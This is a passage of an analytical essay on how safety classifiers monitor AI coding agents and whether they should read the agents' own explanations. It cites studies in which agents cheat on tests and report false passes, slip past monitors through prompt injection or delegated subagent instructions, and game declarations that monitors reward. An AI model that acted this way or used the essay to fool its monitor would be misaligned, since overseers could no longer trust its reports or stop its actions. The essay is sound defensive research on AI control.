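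Auto mode performs much worse when requests are deliberately vague. Ji and colleagues tested it in April 2026 on their 128 ambiguous requests, which produced 253 actions that changed something. It failed to stop 81% of the unauthorized ones, partly because more than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, and those edits skip the classifier. Of the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues do not think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%, and attribute the gap to the different kind of work.

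Yang and colleagues ran a later version of Claude Code on the same requests. Its classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Codex's reviewer, which reads the agent's visible updates and the tool outputs, missed 78 of 84 unauthorized actions. The results aren't directly comparable because each classifier judged its own agent's actions, but reading more of the transcript didn't make Codex's reviewer reliable.

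When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's classifier missed 2 of the 24. Its rate of wrongful blocks was 2%, compared with 42% when they resubmitted the actions with the original requests. A blind classifier can work well if the user's instructions define what the agent may do.

### When one agent instructs another

Hiding the agent's messages also requires knowing which ones they are. When Claude Code divides a job among several agents, an orchestrating agent's instruction to a subagent arrives as a user message, so a classifier that keeps user messages will treat it as coming from the user.

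In the branch example, the orchestrating agent might tell a subagent to "delete these seven remote branches, which belong to us". The subagent's classifier cannot tell from the subagent's transcript that another agent wrote this instruction. It looks like a direct request from the user for the exact action the classifier is judging, which is the strongest authorization there is.

Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the orchestrating agent hands over the task, while the transcript still shows that the agent wrote the instruction. The classifier can block the handover. It runs again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it, but can then only add a warning to the results. By November 2026, Anthropic had extended the review to messages that Claude sends to other agents.

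The check at handover is harder than an ordinary one because the classifier has to judge an instruction before the commands exist, so it must predict what the subagent will do. If it approves a vague instruction, the subagent's classifier may later treat that instruction as the user's consent, and the mistake described in the previous section can happen again in the subagent.

### Comparisons with people and with Codex

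Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, partly because of a comparison with human reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect.

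The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

This is strong evidence that a blind classifier can notice clearly dangerous commands better than tired people can. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code, although ordinary users also approve 97% of permission prompts. The study didn't include a classifier that read the agent's explanations, so it can't show whether hiding them helped.

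Anthropic also compared real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in the people and their work could explain some of the gap.

A comparison with Codex is more relevant to what a classifier should read. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. The planted instructions were meant to make the agent leak data, commit fraud or cause other harm. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

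| Agent | Without a classifier | With its product's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude's lower rate of successful attacks in the right-hand column could come almost entirely from the models, rather than from using a classifier that doesn't read the agent's messages. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without a classifier, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Many more attacks succeeded against Codex without its reviewer, which cut the success rate by about two-thirds.

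The two classifiers also use different models and instructions, apart from differing in their access to the agent's messages. Auto mode's classifier doesn't read tool outputs, and auto mode adds the detector that scans those outputs for attacks. To isolate the effect of hiding the agent's messages, testers would have to run the same classifier on the same proposed actions with and without them. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review after these tests.

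The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Later in August, his *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reported that an outside security researcher had got harmful actions past auto mode.

### Separating protection from control

Nuclear engineers have long followed a similar principle. A power plant has control systems, which keep the reactor running as its operators want, and a protection system, which shuts it down when conditions become dangerous. Criterion 24 of the US General Design Criteria requires them to be separate enough that if part of a control system fails, or a part that both systems share, what remains still meets every requirement for the protection system's reliability, redundancy and independence. The criterion, reproduced in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Acceptance Criteria and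 Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (1997), adds that "interconnection of the protection and control systems shall be limited" so that safety is not significantly impaired.

Suppose a reactor's control and protection systems rely on the same temperature sensor, and it gets stuck at a low reading. The control system raises the power because the reactor seems too cool, and the same false reading keeps the protection system from shutting the reactor down. An agent's false belief that it owns some branches can likewise both create a danger and hide it. The belief leads the agent to propose deleting the branches, and if the classifier reads and accepts the agent's claim of ownership, it approves the deletion.

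However, the criterion allows shared parts as long as the protection system still works when they fail. For a classifier, this would mean that it must still meet its safety requirements when a declaration is false or missing. A blind classifier satisfies that condition, but so could one that uses declarations only to become stricter. Auto mode is more restrictive than the nuclear rule requires.

Separation also doesn't guarantee that two systems will fail independently. The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* acknowledged that the Commission had not yet worked out requirements for "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of backup parts, and listed Criterion 24 among the rules affected. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* warns that a software bug can have the same effect on separate controllers. Likewise, a classifier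 can share a weakness with the agent even if it never reads the agent's explanation, particularly if the same company trained both models.

A reactor's protection system also has the advantage of receiving pressure and temperature measurements from the reactor itself. Auto mode's classifier mostly has to infer the state of the user's files and servers from commands that the agent wrote.

### What the classifier loses

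Removing tool outputs deprives the classifier of information about where the agent got the things it names. Suppose an agent wants to cancel "job abc123" on a shared computing cluster, and the user never mentioned that job. The agent may have found the ID in a list of the user's jobs, picked a similar one belonging to a colleague, or made it up. The command is identical in all three cases. Anthropic accepts this loss in exchange for protection against planted instructions.

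When Yang and colleagues stated explicitly which jobs the agent could cancel, classifiers that didn't see tool outputs still missed 60% of the unauthorized cancellations, because the commands contained only job numbers. Adding the outputs, which showed each job's owner and project, reduced the misses to 4%. Across all kinds of action, the miss rate fell from 9% to 2%. With the original, vague requests, adding the outputs hadn't reduced misses at all. Knowing who owns a job helps the classifier much more when it also knows whose jobs the agent may cancel.

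This loss comes from hiding tool outputs, so it isn't an argument for showing the classifier the agent's prose. A designer could show the classifier the outputs and still hide the prose, but the outputs might contain planted instructions. Anthropic has chosen a narrower remedy, in which Claude Code gives the classifier a few facts about the code repository.

A classifier that doesn't see the agent's prose will miss any explanation that reveals a mistake or admits to breaking a rule, but a separate monitor can still read it. Anthropic considers auto mode and chain-of-thought monitoring complementary, because a model that hides its intentions may still propose an action that breaks a rule, and a model whose actions look harmless may reveal its intentions in its reasoning. If the separate monitor can only block actions, the agent cannot use a persuasive explanation to get one approved.

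Explanations that would justify a harmless action are harder to recover, and without them the classifier blocks some legitimate work. Anthropic's 0.4% rate suggests that this is rare in its employees' everyday use, and a blocked agent usually finds another way after one retry. The rate can be much higher elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's classifier blocked about 12% of authorized actions in a set of banking and workplace-messaging tasks that also contained planted instructions. Nobody has shown how many of those blocks the agent's explanations would have prevented.

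The agent can still give the user its explanation. If the user then describes the action in a new message, the classifier can read that message and allow the action, unless the action breaks a rule that Anthropic doesn't let users override in auto mode, such as the rule against leaking data. In the branch example, the user could write, "Delete those seven branches from the server." A bare "yes" may not be enough, because the classifier doesn't read the question the user is answering. When Claude Code runs without a way to ask the user, it ends the process after repeated blocks.

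## The case for treating the declaration as a claim to be checked

A third option is to check the agent's account rather than trust it or hide it from the classifier. The classifier, or the software around it, uses the declaration to decide what to look up, but treats the action more leniently only if something outside the agent's control confirms what the agent said. In the branch example, the agent's claim of ownership counts in its favor only if the log confirms it for all seven branches.

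The declaration is useful here because it directs the software's search. OpenAI makes a related point about ordinary security logs, which record that a process started or a file changed but leave security staff to work out why. A stated reason gives them something specific to confirm or rule out. Designers could implement this approach with four rules, each of which has a drawback and leaves some cases uncovered.

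### Record the declaration before the action

The agent states what it is going to do, the harness stores the statement where the agent can't edit it, and software flags any action that doesn't match it. If the agent said it would delete local branches and then proposes to delete branches on the server, the mismatch triggers a review, even if the command looks reasonable by itself.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running many agents together, includes most of this. Under AOS, a plan doesn't authorize anything, the system keeps its record of what the agents do separate from the plan, and a change to an approved plan may require a new policy check. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, treats some departures from a plan as early warnings. In one pattern it describes, a subagent plans to verify its data, skips that step, and then claims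 to have done it.

The statement has to come first because an agent's later account may be a poor guide to what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' stated plans and final reports with their tool-call logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. The average report mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions. Reports resembled the log when agents followed their plans, but the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. One agent reported that all tests passed in a session where it had never run them.

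This rule causes false alarms because agents often depart from their plans. In the same collection, they abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. The size of the departure didn't predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35).

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera et al., 2026) used a stricter test. A run passed only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, though it could take other actions in between. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of runs passed on three benchmarks and 42% to 68% on a fourth. Agents rarely followed long plans. On one set of web-browsing tasks, Qwen3.6 followed 32% of its plans with four or five steps and 4% of those with more than ten.

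A classifier that flagged every departure would therefore be useless. It would probably do better to ignore the order of the steps and compare only the files, servers and accounts the agent said it would touch. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's results don't rule this out, because their study sorted actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Under that scheme, switching from local to remote branches might not count as a departure.

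The rule misses an agent that announces a harmful action and then carries it out. For example, an agent that wrongly believes seven branches are its own may declare "I will delete my seven branches from the server" and then run a command that matches the declaration exactly. A vague declaration such as "tidy the repository" also makes a mismatch hard to find, because many actions would fit it.

### Let the declaration narrow permissions but never widen them

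Under this rule, which the system of Wang and colleagues already follows, the agent gets only the actions that it says it needs and that the user and operator allow. If it asks for an action they don't allow, somebody with the authority to grant it has to agree.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the principle as "Context informs; grants authorize." It applies the same principle to delegation, so an agent can give a subagent only permissions that the agent already has.

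Narrowing an agent's access is useful because agents often have far more than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub, a service where developers store and share code. With one common type of access token, a user can give an agent about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. If the agent declares that it only needs to read one repository, the harness can withdraw all other access until the task is over.

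*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) computes an agent's permissions from its assigned task rather than from the agent's own estimate of what it needs. It notes that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. Phones have a similar system, in which apps declare the permissions they want and users grant them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests extending this to skills, add-ons that equip an agent for particular kinds of work. A skill would declare its permissions, the user would approve them, and the harness would enforce them at every tool call.

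The drawback is that nobody knows at the start exactly what a task will need. An agent fixing a bug may discover that the fault is in another repository. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends adjusting an agent's permissions as its task evolves, with explicit authorization for any increase. But each increase produces another request, and users tend to approve requests without reading them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging these systems by their false denials and the burden on users, as well as the attacks they prevent.

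This rule also does not prevent harm within the permitted set. An agent that is allowed to delete branches, and declares that it will, can still delete the wrong ones. An agent with something to hide can declare that it needs everything in *P* and so keep all of its permissions.

### Compare the claimed document class with the content and destination

When a model says that a text is fiction or a security report, software can examine what the text contains and where it is going. If an agent describes a file as a chapter of a novel about a hacker, a classifier can check whether the file contains working commands and real server addresses. The harness can check whether the agent is saving it with the rest of the manuscript or in a folder whose contents run automatically. Similarly, sending a security report to the company's security team fits the label, while posting it on a public website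 doesn't.

Auto mode, whose classifier never sees the agent's prose, already checks some destinations. Before Claude Code sends code to a repository, the classifier receives the repository's status (public, private or trusted). Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The report was the same both times, and auto mode blocked the second attempt because of its destination. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch between the request and the role's powers.

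Anthropic added some of these facts after tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the ones that got past auto mode. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether the repository was public or private and the state of git, the program that tracks changes to code. It also added rules about which kinds of data may go where.

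Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The attacks were held out, so this is good evidence that the changes work beyond the examples Apollo shared. But Anthropic changed the rules and the facts together and didn't publish the effect on harmless actions, so the new version may also block more legitimate work. Because the attacks were also more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use. The improvement also didn't require reading any declarations. When designers know in advance which facts matter, the software can collect them every time, and the agent's account adds less.

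Checking a document class can take a lot of work, since the classifier may have to read a long text and look up its destination. Realistic novels and real security reports will cause false alarms because they contain technical detail. The check also misses genuine fiction that contains usable instructions, and files that the agent saves in a private folder and somebody later publishes.

### Score the action before reading the declaration

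The classifier can first compute a blind score, *s*(*a*, *u*), from the action and the user's request. It then computes a second score that includes the declaration and keeps the higher of the two:

*s*\* = max{ *s*(*a*, *u*), *s*(*a*, *u*, *d*) }

In the earlier example, the agent's remark about ownership lowered the score for the branch deletion from 0.7 to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. Under this rule, the final score stays at 0.7, so the classifier blocks the command. If another command has a blind score of 0.3, but the agent writes that it is getting around the branch protection, the second score might be 0.8, and the classifier would block a command it would otherwise have allowed.

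At any given threshold, this method blocks everything the blind classifier blocks and possibly more, so neither recall nor the false positive rate can fall. For example, suppose a blind classifier has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and reading declarations raises these to 85% and 3%. If 20 of every 1,000 actions are unauthorized, the classifier catches one more unauthorized action and blocks about ten more harmless ones. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad that unauthorized action would have been.

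The two scores have to come from separate passes, because a model that has already read the explanation can't give a blind score. The extra pass adds computation. The rule may also discourage openness. If developers train an agent on tasks where this classifier can stop it, an agent that writes bland explanations will finish more tasks than one that discloses its shortcuts. The rule also misses any harmful action that has an innocent description and looks acceptable without it.

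The declaration can never lower the score, so it can't correct a high score for a harmless action. Only confirmed facts can do that. If the log shows that the agent created the branches, the software can add this fact to the first pass, where it may lower the score.

Even true facts can mislead if the agent decides which ones the classifier sees. An agent might point to the log showing that it created a branch, even though a colleague has since added a week's work to that branch. The software should therefore fetch a standard set of facts for each kind of action, such as who last changed a branch, and use the declaration only to add to that set.

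### Labels that tools give themselves

Software developers have already faced a version of this problem with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and a program called a client, such as a coding agent's harness, uses them. The server can attach labels, called annotations, that describe how each tool behaves. These annotations are declarations by the tool's supplier rather than the monitored model, but the client still has to decide whether to trust them.

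Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, explains the four behavioral labels, which state whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a label is missing, the client should assume the least safe value. Because these defaults are cautious, any label that departs from them makes the tool look safer, which gives a dishonest supplier a reason to add one.

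The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification says that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." *Class ToolAnnotations*, from the documentation for one of the protocol's official software kits, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

The wording was a compromise. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore labels from untrusted servers. MCP now distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint should still be useful if some servers get it wrong. If safety depends on a statement being true, permissions, network controls or a sandbox should enforce it.

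Clients often decide only once whether to trust a server. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it, and make no further distinction.

Codex uses the labels to decide which tool calls need approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a tool with a destructive label always needs approval, even if it also has a read-only label. As with taking the higher of two scores, the reassurance doesn't cancel the warning. But *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (2026), an independent developer's guide, describes a Codex setting that lets tools with a read-only label run without asking. Codex doesn't verify the label, so a malicious server could label a destructive tool read-only and avoid the prompt. The guide recommends allowing only approved servers and relying on the sandbox as the firm boundary.

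### Precedents in computing and auditing

Proof-carrying code shows how far checking can go when the claim is precise enough. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), introduced it so that an operating system could safely run a program from an untrusted source. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), worked through the example of a short machine-code function that adds up the numbers in a list:

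1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which defines what the code may do. In the example, the function may read only valid memory addresses and must return an integer.
2. The producer writes the code and adds invariants, which are statements that must hold at certain points. One invariant is that a particular memory slot in the processor still contains a list each time the loop repeats.
3. The producer runs a program that turns the code, the policy and the invariants into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
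4. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the code.
5. The recipient computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof is valid.

The proof may be difficult to find, but checking it is fast and simple. The recipient has to trust only its own policy and checking software, not the producer. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the code is still safe.

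An operator could use a modest version of this for branches, letting an agent delete one only if the log shows that the agent created it and nobody else has changed it. The agent would submit the relevant log entries with its command, and ordinary software would check them against the log. As in Necula's system, the party that wants permission assembles the evidence, which leaves the recipient the easier job of checking it. This only works for rules that somebody can state exactly, which excludes a rule like "delete the branches the user no longer wants".

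Auditors deal with vaguer claims. When they examine a company's accounts, they ask its management for written representations, which are signed statements on matters such as whether the auditor has received all the relevant information. *Written Representations* (2011), the New Zealand External Reporting Board's version of the international standard ISA 580, treats these statements as necessary evidence, but "they do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own." Even a reliable statement doesn't reduce the other evidence the auditor has to collect.

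If a statement by management conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must investigate. If the conflict remains, the auditor must reconsider management's competence and integrity and decide how far to trust its other statements. A classifier could likewise scrutinize an agent more closely for the rest of the session after it falsely claims four of seven branches.

The standard also requires auditors to decline to give an opinion if the people responsible for the company won't confirm that they prepared the accounts properly and provided all the information. A classifier could similarly require a declaration before risky actions and block those that arrive without one, but this isn't possible if declarations are hidden from it.

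### Replacing a user's claim with a checked one

Users also make claims that affect what a model should do, and some are false. Someone who asks how to exploit a software flaw may say they work in security, but a classifier can't confirm that from what they write. AI companies have begun to check such claims outside the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which OpenAI verifies people's identities before giving them access to more permissive models. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer defensive security requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reports that a successor was in limited preview by May.

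A program like this lets a company relax its rules on the basis of a confirmed fact, but it disadvantages legitimate users who can't or won't complete the checks. Verification establishes who somebody is but not what they will do with a particular answer, and an intruder might take over a verified account. OpenAI combines verification with monitoring. None of this makes the model's statements about its own output more reliable, even when it is working for a verified user.

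### Training models to report their own failures

If developers could make models honest about themselves, checking would matter less. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt. After a model answers, a system message asks it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, the confession earns a separate reward based only on its honesty. Admitting to a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, so the model has nothing to gain by hiding it.

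In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might not learn to lie in its confession as well. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them. A model that maximizes its reward will use the trick. Even if a false denial also had a 50% chance of fooling the judge of the confession, an honest admission would do better as long as the judge could confirm it more than half the time. Confirming an admission is usually easy because the model can show what it did, whereas confirming a denial would require the judge to rule out every possible violation.

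OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose during training and approached 100%.

Across OpenAI's tests, which were meant to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, for instance, it would have concealed or overlooked about 9% of its violations.

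Ordinary agents disclose much less. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, a Qwen model in 69%, and a DeepSeek model in 65%. These three clearly disclosed the conflict in 27% of cases, although they recognized it in their reasoning in 95%. The tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the difference in disclosure rates doesn't measure the effect of confession training, but the results show that agents often leave out problems they have noticed.

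A confession fits the rule that a declaration can raise a classifier's suspicion but not lower it. An admission is easy to check and rarely in the agent's interest. The absence of a confession is weaker evidence, because most of the missed violations in OpenAI's tests happened when the model was confused about its instructions or didn't realize it had made a mistake. An agent that believes the branches are its own sees nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about what the report covers but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

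Another limitation is that OpenAI's confessions come after the answer, too late to stop an agent from deleting a branch. A harness could ask for a confession before it runs a command, but if confessing during training gets the command blocked and the agent loses its task reward as a result, training penalizes honesty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes a different kind of separation, in which the honest reporter is an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't change how the model does that work. Both methods depend on the model's ability to identify what it did and why, and *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that models still can't reliably report their internal states.

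### Purposes that cannot be checked

The main objection to checking declarations is that it works best where they are least needed. Software can look up who created a branch, or whether a repository is public, without asking the agent. But no log records why an agent commented out a line in a test file. If the classifier can be more lenient only when a declaration is confirmed, the agent's explanation can't make it more lenient here, and it does no better on such cases than a classifier that never sees declarations.

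Part of the reply is that many decisions don't depend on purpose. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes training the model to judge whether its answer would be safe rather than whether the user's intentions are good. The model can discuss a risky subject in general terms and leave out the details that would make the answer dangerous. OpenAI reports that this improved safety, particularly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. A classifier can likewise allow an action that would be acceptable for every plausible purpose.

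A stated purpose also has consequences that software can check. If the agent commented out the line to find a fault, it should restore the line before it finishes. The harness can allow the edit, record the stated reason, and block the task from being marked complete until the line is restored. The edit can be allowed temporarily because it is easy to reverse, and the classifier doesn't have to rely on the explanation being true.

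Auditors test intentions in a similar way. XRB suggests considering whether management has carried out its stated intentions in the past, what reasons it gives, whether it is able to do what it says, and whether any other information is inconsistent with its account. Under the standard, an auditor sometimes needs management's statement, as when the value of an investment depends on what management intends to do with it, but even then the statement isn't enough by itself. Software could similarly record how often an agent's explanations turn out to be true, but coding agents abandon harmless plans often enough that this record would probably be noisy.

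These methods don't help when an action is irreversible, its acceptability depends on its purpose, and there is no evidence about that purpose. If the agent says it created the branches in an earlier session whose log is gone, the classifier can't confirm the claim or wait to see what happens. It should ask the user, who may remember the branches or know that nobody needs them. If the agent is running overnight and nobody can answer, the branches stay until morning, even if the agent was right.

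## How much an unverified declaration tells the classifier

Software can't check every declaration, but a classifier could still treat an unverified one as evidence. Probability theory shows how much weight it deserves.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a declaration *d*, the rule is:

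odds that the action is unauthorized, after *d* = odds before *d* × P(*d* | unauthorized) / P(*d* | authorized)

The likelihood ratio is how often agents make the declaration when an action is unauthorized, divided by how often they make it when the action is authorized, among cases with the same action and the same request. If the ratio equals 1, the declaration does not change the odds that the action is unauthorized.

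In the branch example, the agent's remark that the branches were its own lowered the classifier's score from 0.7 to 0.4. That drop is justified only if agents make the remark 3.5 times as often before authorized deletions as before unauthorized ones, for example before 70% of authorized deletions and 20% of unauthorized ones. If they made it before 60% of unauthorized deletions instead, the score should fall only to 0.67, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 should still block the command.

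An agent's silence is also evidence. With rates of 70% and 20%, an agent that doesn't claim the branches is more likely to be exceeding its permission, so the score should rise from 0.7 to 0.86. Over many cases, the average score after the agent has either made the remark or stayed silent must equal the score before. A classifier that lowers its score when agents explain themselves but doesn't raise it when they don't will therefore underestimate the risk.

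Some declarations give the classifier no new information because they only repeat the request. An agent that writes "I am cleaning up old branches, as you asked" would probably write the same sentence whether or not the user wanted these particular branches deleted.

Honest mistakes also limit the value of a declaration, because it can only help the classifier tell apart cases that the agent itself can tell apart. It might still help if the agent is less sure when it is wrong and its wording shows that doubt, as in "I think these are mine."

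### Declarations that cost nothing

Even if agents now make a remark at different rates in the two kinds of case, the difference may shrink once the remark affects verdicts. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that can be sent without expense or effort and that the recipient can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes when such messages can carry information. In its model, a sender who knows a fact sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The two have partly different preferences about that action.

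In their best-known example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, *b*. If *b* is 0, the sender has no reason to lie and can report the number exactly. If *b* is 0.1, exact reports no longer work, because the sender would exaggerate and the receiver would discount the exaggeration. The most informative stable arrangement then has only two messages, which amount to "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". If *b* is 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing from the sender.

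An agent whose goals are close to its user's can give a classifier useful information, at least in broad terms, but an agent that aims only at approval can't. Suppose one declaration leads to approval and another leads to a block. Such agents will make the first declaration whether or not their actions are authorized, because a false declaration carries no penalty. The declaration is then equally common for authorized and unauthorized actions, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the classifier should keep the score it had before reading it.

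Training can produce the same result without deliberate deception. If a certain kind of explanation gets actions approved, and approved actions lead to finished tasks and rewards, training will make that explanation more common whether or not it is true.

Computer scientists study a related problem in which people change whatever a classifier measures. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, described it as a game between a Jury, who designs a classifier *f*, and a Contestant, who knows how the classifier works. Before the classifier judges the Contestant's features *x*, the Contestant may replace them with other features *x′*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*). The Contestant chooses *x′* to maximize

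*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*),

while the Jury wants verdicts that are correct for the original *x*. The Contestant fakes a feature whenever the better verdict is worth more than the cost of faking it.

An agent usually can't change its command without changing what the command does. An agent that is trying to delete the branches gains little by proposing to list them instead. It can easily change a sentence about who owns the branches, so that sentence is one of the first features it would change under pressure. The model also implies that past data can mislead a designer. A declaration may predict harmlessness very well in records from before any classifier used it, and stop doing so once a classifier starts to reward it.

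### A looser threshold for fiction

Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 texts written by a model, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. Of the harmless texts, 1,980 are fiction, and the model labels them as fiction. The classifier wrongly flags 20% of these, because a crime story can resemble instructions for a crime, and 1% of the other 7,920 harmless texts, which makes about 475 false alarms. It also catches 90 of the 100 harmful texts.

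The operator then adopts a looser threshold for text the model labels as fiction. On labelled text, the false positive rate falls from 20% to 4%, but recall falls from 90% to 40%. Total false alarms drop to about 158.

The classifier misses 60% of harmful texts that carry the fiction label and 10% of those that don't. If *q* is the share of harmful texts that carry the label, the classifier misses 60*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 + 50*q*, of every 100 harmful texts.

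| Share of harmful texts labelled fiction (*q*) | Likelihood ratio of the label | Harmful texts missed, of 100 | False alarms avoided per additional miss | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with the original threshold | – | 10 | – | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 15 | 63 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20 | 32 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 35 | 13 | 29% |
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 6 | 20% |

When *q* is 0.1, harmful texts carry the label half as often as harmless ones, so the label is evidence that a text is harmless. Using a looser threshold for labelled texts then prevents about 63 false alarms for each additional miss. When *q* is 0.2, harmful and harmless texts carry the label equally often, so the label alone is no evidence either way. It may still help the classifier interpret a high score, because harmless fiction tends to score high. When *q* is 1, a labelled text is more likely to be harmful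 than the average text, so the looser threshold applies to the texts that need the most scrutiny.

An operator might not notice this deterioration. The number of false alarms stays at 158 whatever *q* is. Even when every harmful text carries the label, a larger share of the alarms is correct than under the original threshold, so the people who review alarms would see an improvement. The additional misses raise no alarms, so to find them the operator would need a separate sample of texts already known to be harmful.

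That sample would have to be recent. In texts collected before the looser threshold existed, *q* might be 0.1, since nobody then had a reason to label harmful text as fiction. Afterwards, a model that learns which texts get through, or a user who asks the model to add the label, can push *q* toward 1. The policy's benefit stays the same, but the number of additional misses can grow from 5 to 50.

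### What fuller transcripts added in ScopeJudge

The likelihood ratio for a real agent's declarations is hard to measure, but a designer can compare a classifier's verdicts with and without them. *ScopeJudge*, the July 2026 benchmark of agents doing security work, comes close to such a comparison. Caldwell and colleagues showed their eight classifier models the same tool calls at five levels of context:

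1. a fixed policy and the proposed call;
2. the same, plus the user's request;
3. the same, plus the agent's earlier tool calls;
4. the same, plus summaries of what those calls returned, written by another instance of the classifier model;
5. the full transcript, with the raw tool outputs, the agent's reasoning and its other prose.

Adding the user's request produced the largest improvement, and without it most of the models caught almost nothing. Only the last level includes anything the agent said about its own actions.

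Caldwell and colleagues summarized accuracy with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and *R* is recall. F1 is high only when both are high. The five penetration testers who labelled the calls averaged an F1 of 0.78 when the team compared each with the majority of the others, which gives an idea of what a good classifier could reach. The table shows F1 for four of the eight models.

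| Classifier model | Request | Plus earlier calls | Plus summarized outputs | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.533 | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.656 |
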